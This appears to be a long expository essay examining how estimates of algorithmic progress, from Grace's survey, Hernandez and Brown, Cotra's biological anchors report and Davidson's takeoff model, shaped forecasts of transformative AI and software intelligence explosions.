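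The same reasoning applied to algorithms gives an explosion that lasts twice as long as the first doubling, or one to ten years for Grace's range. The calculation assumes that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the speed of research, and that each doubling requires no more work than the last. If each doubling required twice as much work as the one before, every doubling would take the same time and there would be no explosion. The returns to software research, the r in Davidson's model, measure how quickly the work gets harder. Yudkowsky used the calculation to argue that research should go substantially faster once researchers can speed up their own thinking, but he did not believe it as a quantitative estimate.

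Grace listed several reasons why past rates might be a poor guide to progress after human-level AI. Superhuman systems would probably be more productive researchers than people. Mature AI would be worth so much that it would attract far more investment, the population would be larger, and technology would be better. All of these would speed up progress. Her warnings about selection and easily tracked metrics are reasons to expect slower progress, since her records may overstate the progress people care about. She did not estimate the size of either effect, so her range of half a year to five years is better read as a starting point than as a forecast.

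Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on how it is measured. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds a roughly constant number of Elo points, so the same history looks exponential in positions and steady in Elo. Grace suggested that people trying to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate should probably measure outputs in the same terms as inputs. The problem also came up in an online discussion of Grace's survey. One reader thought data compression reached diminishing returns quickly when judged by file size, but argued that even a tiny advantage in compressing sensory data could let one species drive another to extinction.

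The survey was more informative about how abrupt an explosion might be. Grace reasoned that large, sudden jumps in capability would make it easier for a small group to get ahead of its competitors and stay there. She found that most improvements were incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years, which is some evidence against sudden jumps, at least while humans do the research.

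### Hanson's puzzle

Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion for years, took more interest in the ratio itself. According to MIRI, he saw an early draft of the survey on a mailing list for discussing Yudkowsky's paper. In June 2013, two months before the survey's release, he asked why algorithms and hardware should improve at such similar rates. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, halving in cost every two years. Hardly any other useful product had improved as fast, yet algorithms seemed to improve at a rate well within a factor of two of hardware's.

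The coincidence was odd because the two kinds of work are organised differently. Huge companies develop hardware through close coordination and expensive internal research, while algorithms seemed to Hanson to come from many small artisans who watch and copy one another. Yudkowsky had noticed the same contrast in chess, where enthusiasts improved their programs with a tiny fraction of the effort that Intel put into its chips.

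Besides Grace's draft, Hanson relied on several published comparisons. One was Grötschel's production-planning model. In another, covering 25 years of progress on sparse linear systems (large sets of equations with mostly zero coefficients), hardware contributed four orders of magnitude and software six. In a third, covering 30 years of work on the N-body problem (calculating the motion of many objects under one another's gravity), hardware contributed seven and software ten. The ratios of software to hardware gains, measured in orders of magnitude, are 1.5 and 1.4.

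Hanson considered four possible common causes:

- Both technologies are digital, which makes formal reasoning about them easier. But he suspected that many other digital technologies had improved much more slowly.
- Both kinds of researcher use software tools that keep getting better. Usual accounts of the two fields, however, give such tools little credit.
- Better algorithms make each new generation of hardware possible. That did not match what he had heard about the chip industry.
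- Better hardware makes it possible to find better algorithms. There may always be plenty of decent ideas that researchers can't explore until they have enough computing power.

He thought the last of these fitted best. He soon added a variant in which researchers already know the better algorithms but can't use them on small machines, because the algorithms have a high fixed overhead that makes them worth using only on large problems.

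If Hanson was right, governments should subsidise hardware research over algorithm research, since better hardware would lead to better algorithms anyway. He also saw less prospect of huge gains from self-improving algorithms. Yudkowsky saw more, because he thought a system could improve its algorithms without waiting for new chips.

### When the two gains are not independent

Later discussion of the coincidence has centred on three possible sources of algorithmic progress: theoretical insights that improve performance on any machine, insights that become useful only at a larger scale, and improvements found through experiments, which require computation. Hanson's hypothesis covers the last two. Each source has different consequences for a model that multiplies the gains from algorithms by the gains from hardware.

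If algorithmic progress comes from insights that don't depend on hardware, multiplying it by hardware progress works well. Algorithms would keep improving at the same pace even if chips stopped getting faster, and a forecaster could estimate the two rates separately. The similarity between the rates would be a coincidence or have some other cause.

Hardware progress can look like algorithmic progress when an insight helps only at large scale. Suppose researchers know two methods for a problem with n items, one that takes n² steps and another that takes 1,000 × n. A machine that can perform 10,000 steps in the time available can handle 100 items with the first method but only 10 with the second, so everyone uses the first. When machines become 10,000 times faster, the second method can handle 100,000 items, which would take the first method 100 times as many steps. A historian would credit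 hardware with four orders of magnitude and algorithms with two, a gain ratio of 0.5, even though nobody had invented anything in the meantime and the algorithmic gain appeared only because machines got faster.

If algorithmic progress comes mainly from experiments, its rate depends on how much computation researchers have. Suppose, as in Davidson's simplified example, that the gap to AGI is six orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose also that spending is constant and that algorithms and hardware have each doubled effective compute every 18 months so far. The table shows how long it would take to cross the gap if hardware progress then slowed, both if algorithmic progress continued at its old rate and if it slowed in proportion.

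| Hardware progress | Algorithms independent of hardware | Algorithms in proportion to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 18 months | 15 years | 15 years |
| Doubles every 36 months | 20 years | 30 years |
| Stops | 30 years | never |

The first row is the same in both columns, so a long record of steady hardware progress can't show which assumption is correct. Most of Grace's evidence comes from such a period. The two assumptions give different results only when hardware departs from its trend, which is when a forecaster most needs to know which one is correct.

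Researchers can also get more computation by spending more. If experiments drive algorithmic progress, growth in spending pays for better algorithms as well as larger training runs. A model that treats the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed will miss the effect on algorithms. Its forecast will be too late if spending on research computation accelerates, and too early if that spending levels off.

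The disagreement matters most for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own progress on a constant amount of hardware. They could do so for as long as they kept finding new ideas, if those ideas didn't depend on hardware. But if new algorithms require larger machines or more experiments, the fixed hardware would eventually limit progress, however capable the systems became.

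As a test, Hanson predicted that sequential algorithms would improve more slowly, while parallel algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. He based this on a change in hardware: by about 2004, chips had largely stopped getting faster at carrying out one step after another, but the number of steps they could carry out at once kept growing.

The record for MIP is compatible with a link between hardware and algorithms. Solver speed doubled about every year in the tests that began in 1991, but only every 40 months in Koch and colleagues' later comparison. Hardware also progressed slowly in that comparison, so the ratio between algorithmic and hardware gains barely changed. However, the earlier ratio relies on an assumed rate of hardware progress, and the later comparison probably understates algorithmic gains. Solver research may also have slowed for reasons unrelated to hardware.

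Other evidence suggests that faster hardware is not enough to produce better algorithms. Sherry and Thompson found that about half of their 113 algorithm families had improved little or not at all, although hardware had become faster for all of them. Their results also make Hanson's coincidence less striking. Several of his examples came from people showing how much algorithms had achieved, and the ratio ranges from about 0.1 to 2.3 across Grace's domains and the later tests. With a range that wide, some domains would have a ratio near 1 even if progress in hardware and algorithms were unrelated. There may be less to explain than Hanson thought, but this doesn't show that the two rates are independent in any particular field.

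### The 2017 restatement

Four years after Grace's survey, AI Impacts restated the ratio in more general terms. Grace's abstract limits the finding to "tasks in these areas", meaning the six she studied. The AI Impacts summary, published on 1 March 2017 and last updated that October, opens with the estimate that algorithmic progress contributes fifty to one hundred percent as much as hardware "to overall performance progress, with low confidence."

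"Overall" could mean the combined progress from hardware and algorithms on the tasks that Grace examined, or progress in computing generally, which her data can't support. AI Impacts listed the six areas below this line and quoted her original sentence, so anyone who read further could find the restriction. A reader who took only the opening line would have a general rule about computing. The phrase "with low confidence" wouldn't prevent this, because it expresses doubt about the number without mentioning that it came from a small group of mostly classical problems.

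AI Impacts attributed the added caution to not having recently examined the topic carefully, rather than to new evidence about the ratio. The rest of the page consists mainly of excerpts and charts from 2013. The broader wording also appeared to cover machine learning, for which the survey gives no ratio.

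## How the biological anchors report set its algorithmic halving times

When Ajeya Cotra wrote her forecast in 2020, she knew of only two papers that tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, Grace's survey and a new study by Hernandez and Brown. She took her main figure from Hernandez and Brown, used Grace's survey only through a colleague's summary, and then used her own judgement to lengthen the halving times. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reproduces her explanation, which she began by admitting that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main component of her model.

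### The requirements that the halving times reduce

Cotra (2020) needed several halving times because she had several estimates of how much computation transformative AI (TAI) would take. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses six hypotheses, each starting from a biological quantity. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines the evolution anchor as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons, and the lifetime anchor as the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The genome anchor assumes a system with about as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

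The other three hypotheses, on which Cotra put the most weight, assume a neural network that performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She estimated training compute by multiplying that rate by the horizon length and by the number of horizons the system must learn from. The horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible, so the median requirement ranges from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to about 10³⁸ FLOP for long ones.

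The choice of a halving time matters even next to a spread of seven orders of magnitude, because a requirement that halves every two years falls a thousandfold in two decades.

The halving times cover only gradual improvements to architectures and learning algorithms. Cotra distinguished these from a breakthrough that would make it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when it had previously been impossible.

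### The image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown compared sixteen image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 by how much arithmetic each needed to match AlexNet, which gets 79.1 percent of test images right when allowed five guesses per image. They calculated this by multiplying the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through them. AlexNet needed 90 passes, while EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient classifier of 2019, needed four, with half as many operations per pass. These two reductions account for the 44-fold saving and the 16-month halving time.

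Cotra described the study as covering six models, which are the ones that set a new record for efficiency. The other ten never did, and two of them needed more computation than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The 16-month halving time therefore describes progress in the best classifier available at each date rather than in the typical new design. That suits a forecast of the largest training runs, whose developers can pick the best method they know of.

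The halving time for image classification is fairly robust. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, when it had almost reached its final accuracy, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one, and a halving time of about 17 months. They also got 17 months when they used a stronger classifier, ResNet-50, as the target.

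Other tasks showed much faster progress. The computation needed to match an early neural translation system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. The computation needed to match the Go program AlphaGo Zero fell eightfold in about a year. OpenAI matched its own system for the video game Dota 2 with a fifth of the computation two months later, though changes to the game during training accounted for some of the original computation. Hernandez and Brown caution against reading the Go and Dota figures as the pace of a whole field, because they come largely from single research groups over short periods. Even without those figures, image classification, Cotra's main source, had the slowest progress of any AI task in the paper.

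These results also imply a higher gain ratio than Grace's range of 0.5 to 1. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the paper, compares the 44-fold algorithmic gain with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law, assuming that hardware doubles every two years. This gives a ratio of 1.6. If hardware doubled every 18 months, its gain would be 25-fold and the ratio would be 1.2.

### The survey at second hand

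Cotra said she did not examine Grace's survey in detail because it largely predated the deep learning boom and mostly covered other kinds of task, and because its results were hard to convert into a reduction in the computation needed for a fixed task. Chess ratings and factoring records are hard to convert in this way, but the problem hardly applies to SAT and MIP solvers, for which Grace's data are already running times on fixed problems.

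Instead, Cotra relied on "Paul", who knew the survey. He thought its six domains were consistent with progress similar to, but slightly slower than, what Hernandez and Brown found, with the computation needed for a fixed result halving every 13 to 36 months. "Paul" is almost certainly Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Cotra names him and Dario Amodei as the technical advisers whose discussions with her led to the report, though she warns readers not to treat it as representing their views. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier Astral Codex Ten post about the report, also says Christiano assisted her. He also knew the newer evidence, since Hernandez and Brown thank him and Grace for conversations or comments on their paper.

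Cotra's main text gives Christiano's range without the working behind it. One possible reconstruction starts from the gain ratio, rearranged to give a halving time:

**halving time = hardware doubling time ÷ gain ratio**

If hardware doubles every 18 months, Grace's range becomes halving times of 18 to 36 months. The upper end exactly matches that of Christiano's range, 13 to 36 months, but his lower end can't come from the same calculation. Grace's highest ratio is twice her lowest, so the longest halving time must be twice the shortest at any pace of hardware progress, and 36 months is almost three times 13.

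The lower end is easier to explain from individual domains. The table converts the main evidence in Grace's survey into halving times, assuming a hardware doubling time of 18 months where the source gives only a ratio.

| Evidence in the survey | Reported progress | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, summary | 5–15% a year | 5–14 years |
| SAT, main comparison | 19% less time each year | just over 3 years |
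| Chess, Go, fusion simulations | gain ratio of about 1 | about 18 months |
| MIP | speed doubled about every year | about 12 months |
| Spin-system simulations | 10⁷-fold in 25 years | 13 months |
| Factoring, machine learning | no usable split or conversion | none |

Christiano may have taken 13 months from the fastest domains and 36 months from the bottom of Grace's overall range, but he may have arrived at these figures quite differently.

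SAT solving doesn't fit his range of 13 to 36 months well. The rate in Grace's summary is far too slow, and the rate in her main comparison is much closer but still slightly outside the range. Of the two intervals in that comparison, only the faster one, with a halving time of about 19 months, falls within the range. Factoring and machine learning give no halving time, so the claim that six domains are consistent with the range rests on three of them: games, physics simulations and optimisation.

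The conversion also depends on the assumed hardware doubling time. Hernandez and Brown, Cotra's main source, use two years, which converts Grace's ratios to halving times of 24 to 48 months. A forecaster could get a noticeably slower rate from the same survey by using their hardware figure.

### One set of solver timings in both sources

Besides the image classifiers, Cotra cited Hernandez and Brown for the 13-month halving in MIP solving times, which gave her a second source of evidence from classical algorithms. Most of this evidence comes from an experiment that Grace had already used, so it gives little independent support to the fast end of Christiano's range.

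Bixby (2012) confirms in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* that he ran all twelve CPLEX releases on identical computers in late 2007. He multiplied the average speedups between successive releases to get a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown then added his results for Gurobi, which was initially about as fast as the last of these releases and had become 16.2 times faster by 2012.

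The two factors multiply to a gain of about 470,000-fold, or nearly 19 doublings in 21 years. Almost 15 of those doublings come from the CPLEX releases, over which speed doubled every 13 months. Grace reported on the same releases. Her survey gives 1,852 problems and Bixby gives 1,892, but the experiment appears to be the same. Treating the MIP trend in Hernandez and Brown as confirmation of the one in Grace therefore counts most of the data twice.

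The trend is also less even than a single halving time suggests. A 1998 CPLEX release brought a more than tenfold speedup. According to Bixby, commercial solvers had ignored some thirty years of relevant theory, and CPLEX's developers set out to include as much of it as they could at once. Without that release, the halving time between 1991 and 2007 would be about 17 months. Hernandez and Brown add that Bixby headed Gurobi when he did the analysis and had an incentive to show large gains.

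Cotra dated the trend from 1996 to 2017, which can't be right because the data were published in 2012. Using 1991 to 2012 instead would not change the rate, since both periods are 21 years long.

She also followed Hernandez and Brown in calling the subject linear programming, but the 13-month trend is for a harder problem on which solvers were still improving quickly. The 3,300-fold gain for ordinary linear programs took from 1988 to 2004, a halving every 16 months. Bixby found almost no further improvement by 2012, so the halving time over the whole period is about two years.

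### The upward adjustment

Cotra suspected that both sources overstated the pace of algorithmic progress relevant to transformative AI. They measured narrow problems with simple, well-defined benchmarks that large groups of researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could reduce the cost of training one only by working on proxies. For example, a better architecture for language models might also help with more general systems.

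She also thought that halving the cost might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Suppose that two such problems each account for half the cost at first, and that the cost of one halves every 16 months and the cost of the other every four years. After eight years, the first has become 64 times cheaper and the second only four times. The total cost has fallen by a factor of about 7.5, equivalent to halving every 33 months. The slower problem limits the overall decline because it soon makes up nearly all of the remaining cost. If all the costs fell at the same rate, having several problems would make no difference.

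Hernandez and Brown had argued for an adjustment in the other direction. Their measurements start with AlexNet, so they leave out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Before 2012, matching AlexNet's accuracy would have meant enlarging an older system, perhaps at enormous cost. They suggest that a new capability might represent a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more, and that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability appears than after.

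Cotra argues that researchers can't yet optimise the cost of a transformative model because none exists, so the cost should fall slowly. On Hernandez and Brown's argument, the absence of such a model would mean that some of the largest savings are still to come. The efficiency records don't show which argument is right, because each record starts only after some system has succeeded at the task.

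There were also smaller reasons to expect faster progress. Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the newer classifiers for AlexNet's accuracy, and didn't count savings from lower-precision arithmetic or better use of the chips. Cotra acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" about the adjustment, and that some readers would prefer shorter halving times.

She settled on these values. The last column, which isn't from her report, gives the year in which efficiency would reach her limit if it improved at a constant rate from 2020.

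| Hypothesis | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time | Approximate limit on total gain | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 2047 |
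| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 2053 |

Cotra assumed that a technically harder problem leaves more room for better algorithms, so larger compute requirements generally fall faster and further. Even the fastest of these rates is much slower than the one for image classifiers, which has a halving time of 16 months. Over ten years, a three-year halving time gives a tenfold gain, a two-year halving time gives a 32-fold gain, and a 16-month halving time gives about a 180-fold gain.

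### What would change without the survey

It is unclear from the final values how much Cotra relied on Christiano's summary. She could have reached two years by lengthening the 16 months for image classifiers by half, using that figure alone, or by taking roughly the middle of the summary's 13-to-36-month range without further adjustment. Three years is the top of that range, and only the lifetime anchor's 3.5 years is above it.

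Without the survey, every measured halving time in Cotra's evidence would have been 17 months or less. Her values of two to three years would then have been longer than any of those measurements, and she would have had to defend them by judgement alone. The summary made them look compatible with past experience. But her reasons for lengthening the halving times don't depend on the survey, and she might well have chosen the same numbers without it.

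Suppose instead that she had dropped the survey and used 16 months unadjusted. The effect on the forecast would have depended heavily on her limits. As a simplified example, take the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and a developer who can afford 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Let the price of computation halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra estimated, and let spending double every two years without a ceiling. The developer can then afford the training run in these years:

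| Algorithmic halving time | With the 1,000-fold limit | With no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 2043 | 2039 |
| 2 years | 2043 | 2042 |
| 3 years | 2045 | 2045 |

With the limit, shortening the halving time from two years to 16 months does not change the date. Algorithms reach the limit in 2033 instead of 2040, but either way the developer then has to wait for cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Without the limit, the shorter halving time brings the date forward by about three years. Cotra used a probability distribution for the requirement, not a single number, so a shorter halving time would still have raised her probabilities for dates before algorithms reach the limit.

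The classical evidence may therefore have been more relevant to the limits than to the rates. MIP solvers improved about 470,000-fold in 21 years, more than Cotra allowed under any hypothesis for the rest of the century. The spin-system simulations in Grace's survey improved ten million-fold. These two problems are among the fastest-improving on record, and progress can also stall, as it did in ordinary linear programming after a 3,300-fold gain. Still, a limit of 100-fold or 1,000-fold looks low compared with all three gains.

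Older domains also offered some evidence that a trend can last. The image-classifier data cover seven years, but Cotra had to project algorithmic progress over several decades. Hernandez and Brown thought exponential progress in AI would be more likely to continue if it was part of a longer-running trend in optimisation problems, and they pointed to chess, Go, SAT solving and operations research as possible precedents. They cited Grace for this comparison, so her survey had some influence on Cotra's main source even where Cotra didn't use it herself.

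### Objections before 2023

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected mainly to the forecast's dependence on Moore's law. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, almost any requirement becomes affordable, and the biological detail adds little. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats a side remark about algorithms as the more important part of the critique. Nostalgebraist quoted Cotra's admission that she had spent the least time on this component, and observed that she had based its forecast on one paper about image classifiers. The complaint was that she had put her effort into the wrong parts of the model.

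That description leaves out the MIP trend and Christiano's summary, but the basic criticism holds. The MIP trend came from the same paper, and the summary was a second-hand account of a survey that Cotra had chosen not to examine. Her report covers the rate of algorithmic progress in far less detail than matters such as how many parameters a brain-like network would need, even though algorithmic progress supplied about a third of the early growth in effective compute.

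Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and expected faster algorithmic progress than she did. He also thought her model was overconfident because it treated core variables, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers instead of probability distributions that change over time. Cotra let readers enter their own values in spreadsheets, but her own probabilities for early dates didn't account for the possibility that her halving times were much too long.

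Cotra could easily have justified a distribution of halving times from her evidence. Christiano's range alone runs from 13 to 36 months, which over ten years means a gain of anywhere from 600-fold to tenfold. The retrospective suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis using distributions might have shown how much the forecast depended on the halving time. That analysis would also have needed to vary the limits on total algorithmic progress, because otherwise faster halving would have changed little after the 2030s.

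Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He distrusted the biological anchors and expected a paradigm change that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. He thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Cotra distinguishes breakthroughs from incremental progress and so acknowledges that such changes can happen, but her halving times apply only to incremental progress.

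Hernandez and Brown guessed that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed at least 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level at Go by scaling alone. AlphaGo's developers published their results in 2016, and a two-year halving time implies less than a threefold saving over those three years. Nobody ran the experiment, but if the guess is even roughly right, a smooth trend can badly underestimate progress on a capability that doesn't exist yet.

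*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that, as of 2026, the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected has not occurred, but that he was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did. It attributes her late dates to her underestimating incremental progress, a judgement that relies on measurements made after her report.

In August 2022, Cotra revised her median date for transformative AI to 2040. The original report's median was 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten.

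## How Davidson's takeoff model turned a rate of progress into returns on research

Cotra's halving times don't depend on how many people are working on better algorithms. That is a tolerable simplification for a forecast that ends when somebody can afford to train a transformative system. Davidson wanted to model the years just before that point, when AI systems already do some of the research, so he needed to know how much more progress additional research would produce.

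### From calendar time to research input

Davidson took his answer from growth economics. In the semi-endogenous growth model, a standard account of research, progress depends on all the research done so far, and each improvement usually takes more work than the last. The *Takeoff speeds report* expresses this relationship with a single number, r. Each time cumulative research input doubles, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times:

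**algorithmic efficiency = constant × (cumulative research input)^r**

For instantaneous rates, this becomes:

**growth of efficiency = r × growth of cumulative research input**

Davidson's central value of r for software is 1.25, so doubling all the research ever done on AI algorithms would multiply their efficiency by 2^1.25, or about 2.4. Doubling efficiency requires 74 percent more total research, and each further doubling takes 1.74 times as much new research as the one before. Research gets harder at any value of r, but more slowly when r is higher.

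Davidson's approach and Cotra's give different results when the growth rate of research effort changes. Suppose effort has long grown at 20 percent a year, so that all past research amounts to five years of work at the current level. If effort then stops growing, cumulative research doubles after five years and again after another ten. With r at 1.25, efficiency improves about sixfold over those 15 years, whereas a fixed halving time of 30 months would give a 64-fold improvement. If effort instead keeps growing at a steady rate, both approaches produce a constant halving time, so data from a period of steady growth can't distinguish between them.

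Yudkowsky proposed a similar model for chess programs in 2013. Davidson describes his report as a quantitative framework for the factors that Yudkowsky's paper discusses qualitatively.

To get a growth rate from r, Davidson had to forecast research spending. He expected governments and large companies to "wake up" to the economic value of advanced AI and invest heavily. Spending on software research, adjusted for inflation, had been growing at about 20 percent a year, and he guessed it would then grow at 25 percent. Multiplying that by his r of 1.25 gives 31 percent annual growth in algorithmic efficiency, a doubling every 27 months. Cotra's halving times correspond to about 28 percent, so the two models assume nearly the same rate of algorithmic progress until AI contributes to the research.

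The 31 percent is also a long-run figure, because r applies to cumulative research, which responds slowly to a change in spending. If spending growth jumps from 20 to 25 percent, efficiency still grows at 25 percent at first, then at about 29 percent after five years and nearly 31 percent after ten.

### Where the value of 1.25 comes from

Estimating r requires two historical growth rates, one for efficiency and one for research. For efficiency, Davidson used the 16-month halving time for image classifiers from OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which is equivalent to efficiency growth of 52 percent a year. He describes this as a fall in the computation needed to run a classifier, but the figure is for training one. The error matters little because he elsewhere gives a halving time of 15 months for runtime computation.

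For research, Davidson used a measure from Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation, which counts the people who published papers in three branches of machine learning and weights them by the average salary of scientists in their countries. After he corrected for inflation, the measure grew between 2012 and 2020 by 20 percent a year in computer vision, 36 percent in language processing and 42 percent in work on graphs. He suspected all three figures were too high, because the number of distinct authors is a poor guide to the number of full-time researchers, and a national average salary overstates the contribution of newcomers, who are mostly young.

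Dividing 52 percent by the 20 percent for computer vision gives about 2.5. Davidson then halved this figure, following Cotra's argument that progress in image classification is faster than the progress relevant to transformative AI. He added that people may measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. He also thought the estimate might be too low, since some new algorithms save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. But he kept the adjustment, mainly to stay consistent with Cotra.

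The choice of branch affects r as much as the halving does. After halving, r would be about 0.7 using the research growth for language processing and about 0.6 using the growth for graphs. Those calculations would pair one field's results with another field's researchers, which is a good reason to prefer computer vision. Still, an AGI would presumably draw on several branches, and Davidson acknowledges that he would probably have chosen a lower r if he had started from the 42 percent.

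Davidson's supporting evidence consists of OpenAI's measurements on other AI tasks and of conversations with people who thought language models had recently improved faster than image classifiers. Neither Grace's survey nor any classical problem, such as mixed integer programming, appears in this derivation. A footnote directs readers to a discussion of software trends outside AI, but the calculation uses no numbers from those trends.

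Evidence from classical algorithms therefore affects the central value of r only through Cotra's estimates. Davidson treats her halving times of two to three years as roughly 30 months, nearly twice the 16 months for image classifiers, so he halves r from 2.5 to 1.25. Even if Christiano's summary of Grace's survey had fully determined Cotra's halving times, the survey would account only for this reduction in r.

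Christiano's whole range would have allowed a much wider choice of r. With research growth of 20 percent, a 13-month halving time implies an r of 3.2, and a 36-month halving time implies 1.2. This calculation again mixes results from one set of fields with researchers from another, but it puts Davidson's value close to the pessimistic end of the classical range.

Davidson calls his estimates of investment and its effects "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and says that one significant figure would suit them better than the two he usually gives. Rounded to one figure, 1.25 becomes 1, the value at which the model's behaviour changes.

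### Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude

A simple calculation that assumes AI does no research shows the effect of the rate of progress alone. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks. He calls this the effective FLOP gap, and he would not be surprised if it were 10 times or 100 million times.

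On Davidson's reading of Cotra's best-guess figures, spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each initially double about every two and a half years. That is an instantaneous growth rate of 28 percent a year for each and 84 percent in total. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute takes 9.21 ÷ 0.84, or about 11 years. Once the largest training run costs 1 percent of US GDP, Cotra assumes spending grows only 3 percent a year. The total rate then falls to 59 percent, and the same increase takes more than 15 years.

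The table repeats the calculation with other algorithmic halving times, including both ends of Christiano's range. The other two growth rates stay the same within each column.

| Algorithmic halving time | Algorithms' share of initial growth | Years to cross at initial spending growth | Years to cross at 3% spending growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 53% | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| 16 months | 48% | 8.5 | 11.1 |
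| 30 months (Cotra's average) | 33% | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| 36 months | 29% | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| No improvement | 0% | 16.4 | 29.7 |

Moving from 30 months to 36 adds less than a year at the initial pace, while moving to 13 months saves more than three years. The effect is larger after spending slows, because algorithms then account for more of the remaining growth. The size of the gap matters far more than either change. At 84 percent a year, a gap of one order of magnitude takes less than three years to close, and a gap of eight takes about 22.

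These calculations hold each growth rate constant. In Davidson's full model, algorithmic progress speeds up during the crossing because AI systems do a growing share of the research.

### What happens when AI does the research

Davidson divides software research into many tasks and assumes that larger training runs produce AI that can perform more of them. He might assume, for instance, that AI can perform 20 percent of tasks after a run of 10³¹ 2020-FLOP and half of them after a run of 10³⁴. In the simplest version of the model, with a fraction f of tasks automated, research input is:

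**research input = (human researchers)^(1 − f) × (effective compute used for research)^f**

If effective compute grows at 100 percent a year and f is 0.25, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research input, as much as Davidson expected from human investment alone. Human investment still contributes three quarters of its own growth rate, so research input grows by about 44 percent a year, and algorithmic efficiency eventually grows by about 55 percent if r is 1.25. At full automation, the rates are 100 and 125 percent. These figures are too low for a sustained process, because faster algorithmic progress also makes effective compute grow faster.

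The simple version lets output on automated tasks make up for slow progress on the rest. Davidson's full model includes tighter bottlenecks, and he thought AI might have to automate closer to 35 percent of tasks than 25 before it becomes the main source of growth.

Automation also changes how much an error in r matters. If Besiroglu's counts overstated the growth of research by a factor of two, the true r would be twice as high but true research growth would be half as high, so a forecast based on human researchers would come out the same. Davidson points out a similar cancellation for duplicated effort, where doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as much useful work. Allowing for duplication raises his estimate of r by just enough to leave the predicted long-run rate unchanged.

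The first cancellation fails when AI supplies the research. AI's contribution depends on effective compute rather than author counts, so doubling r doubles the resulting rate of progress. A forecaster who has the correct halving time for today's algorithms can therefore still be badly wrong about how fast automated research would improve them.

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose 1,000 AGIs take a year to double the cumulative total of research. If r is 1.25, efficiency rises 2.4-fold in that year, so the same chips can then run about 2,400 AGIs. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the additional AGIs allow it to be finished in about ten months. If r is 0.8, the chips can run only about 1,740 AGIs after the first year, and the second doubling takes nearly 14 months.

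Davidson calls the first case a "software-only singularity", because with a constant r the equations reach infinite efficiency in a finite time. In practice, progress would slow as algorithms approached their physical limits. He calls the second case a fizzle, which may understate what the model implies, because with r below 1 the equations still have algorithms improving without limit, though at a falling rate. Growth in the number of chips could still make progress accelerate.

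The threshold works differently in Yudkowsky's reactor, which grows exponentially whenever k is above 1. Automated research grows exponentially only when r is exactly 1, and faster than exponentially when r is above 1.

The first doubling after AGI could be quick even if r is below 1. In one example, Davidson assumes that 20,000 good researchers currently take two years to double efficiency, or 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of AGI, the next doubling might require 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A company that had trained AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months and devoted a tenth of that computing capacity to research could run about 100 million AGIs. Davidson says this doubling would take about a month, although 4 million researcher-years split among 100 million AGIs comes to about two weeks.

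The next table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed and r stays constant. It uses the values of r at the centre and ends of Davidson's range, along with 1 and the 2.5 he had before halving it.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months | 164 months |
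| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |
| 2.5 | 0.66 | 2.9 months | 2.9 months |
| 5 | 0.57 | 2.3 months | 2.3 months |

Halving the starting rate would double all the times in the table without changing the pattern. Lowering r from 1.25 to 0.8 multiplies the time for ten doublings by about four and the time for twenty by more than twenty. Once AI does the research, r therefore matters more than the starting rate. The last column is only illustrative, since twenty doublings would be a million-fold improvement, which might be physically impossible.

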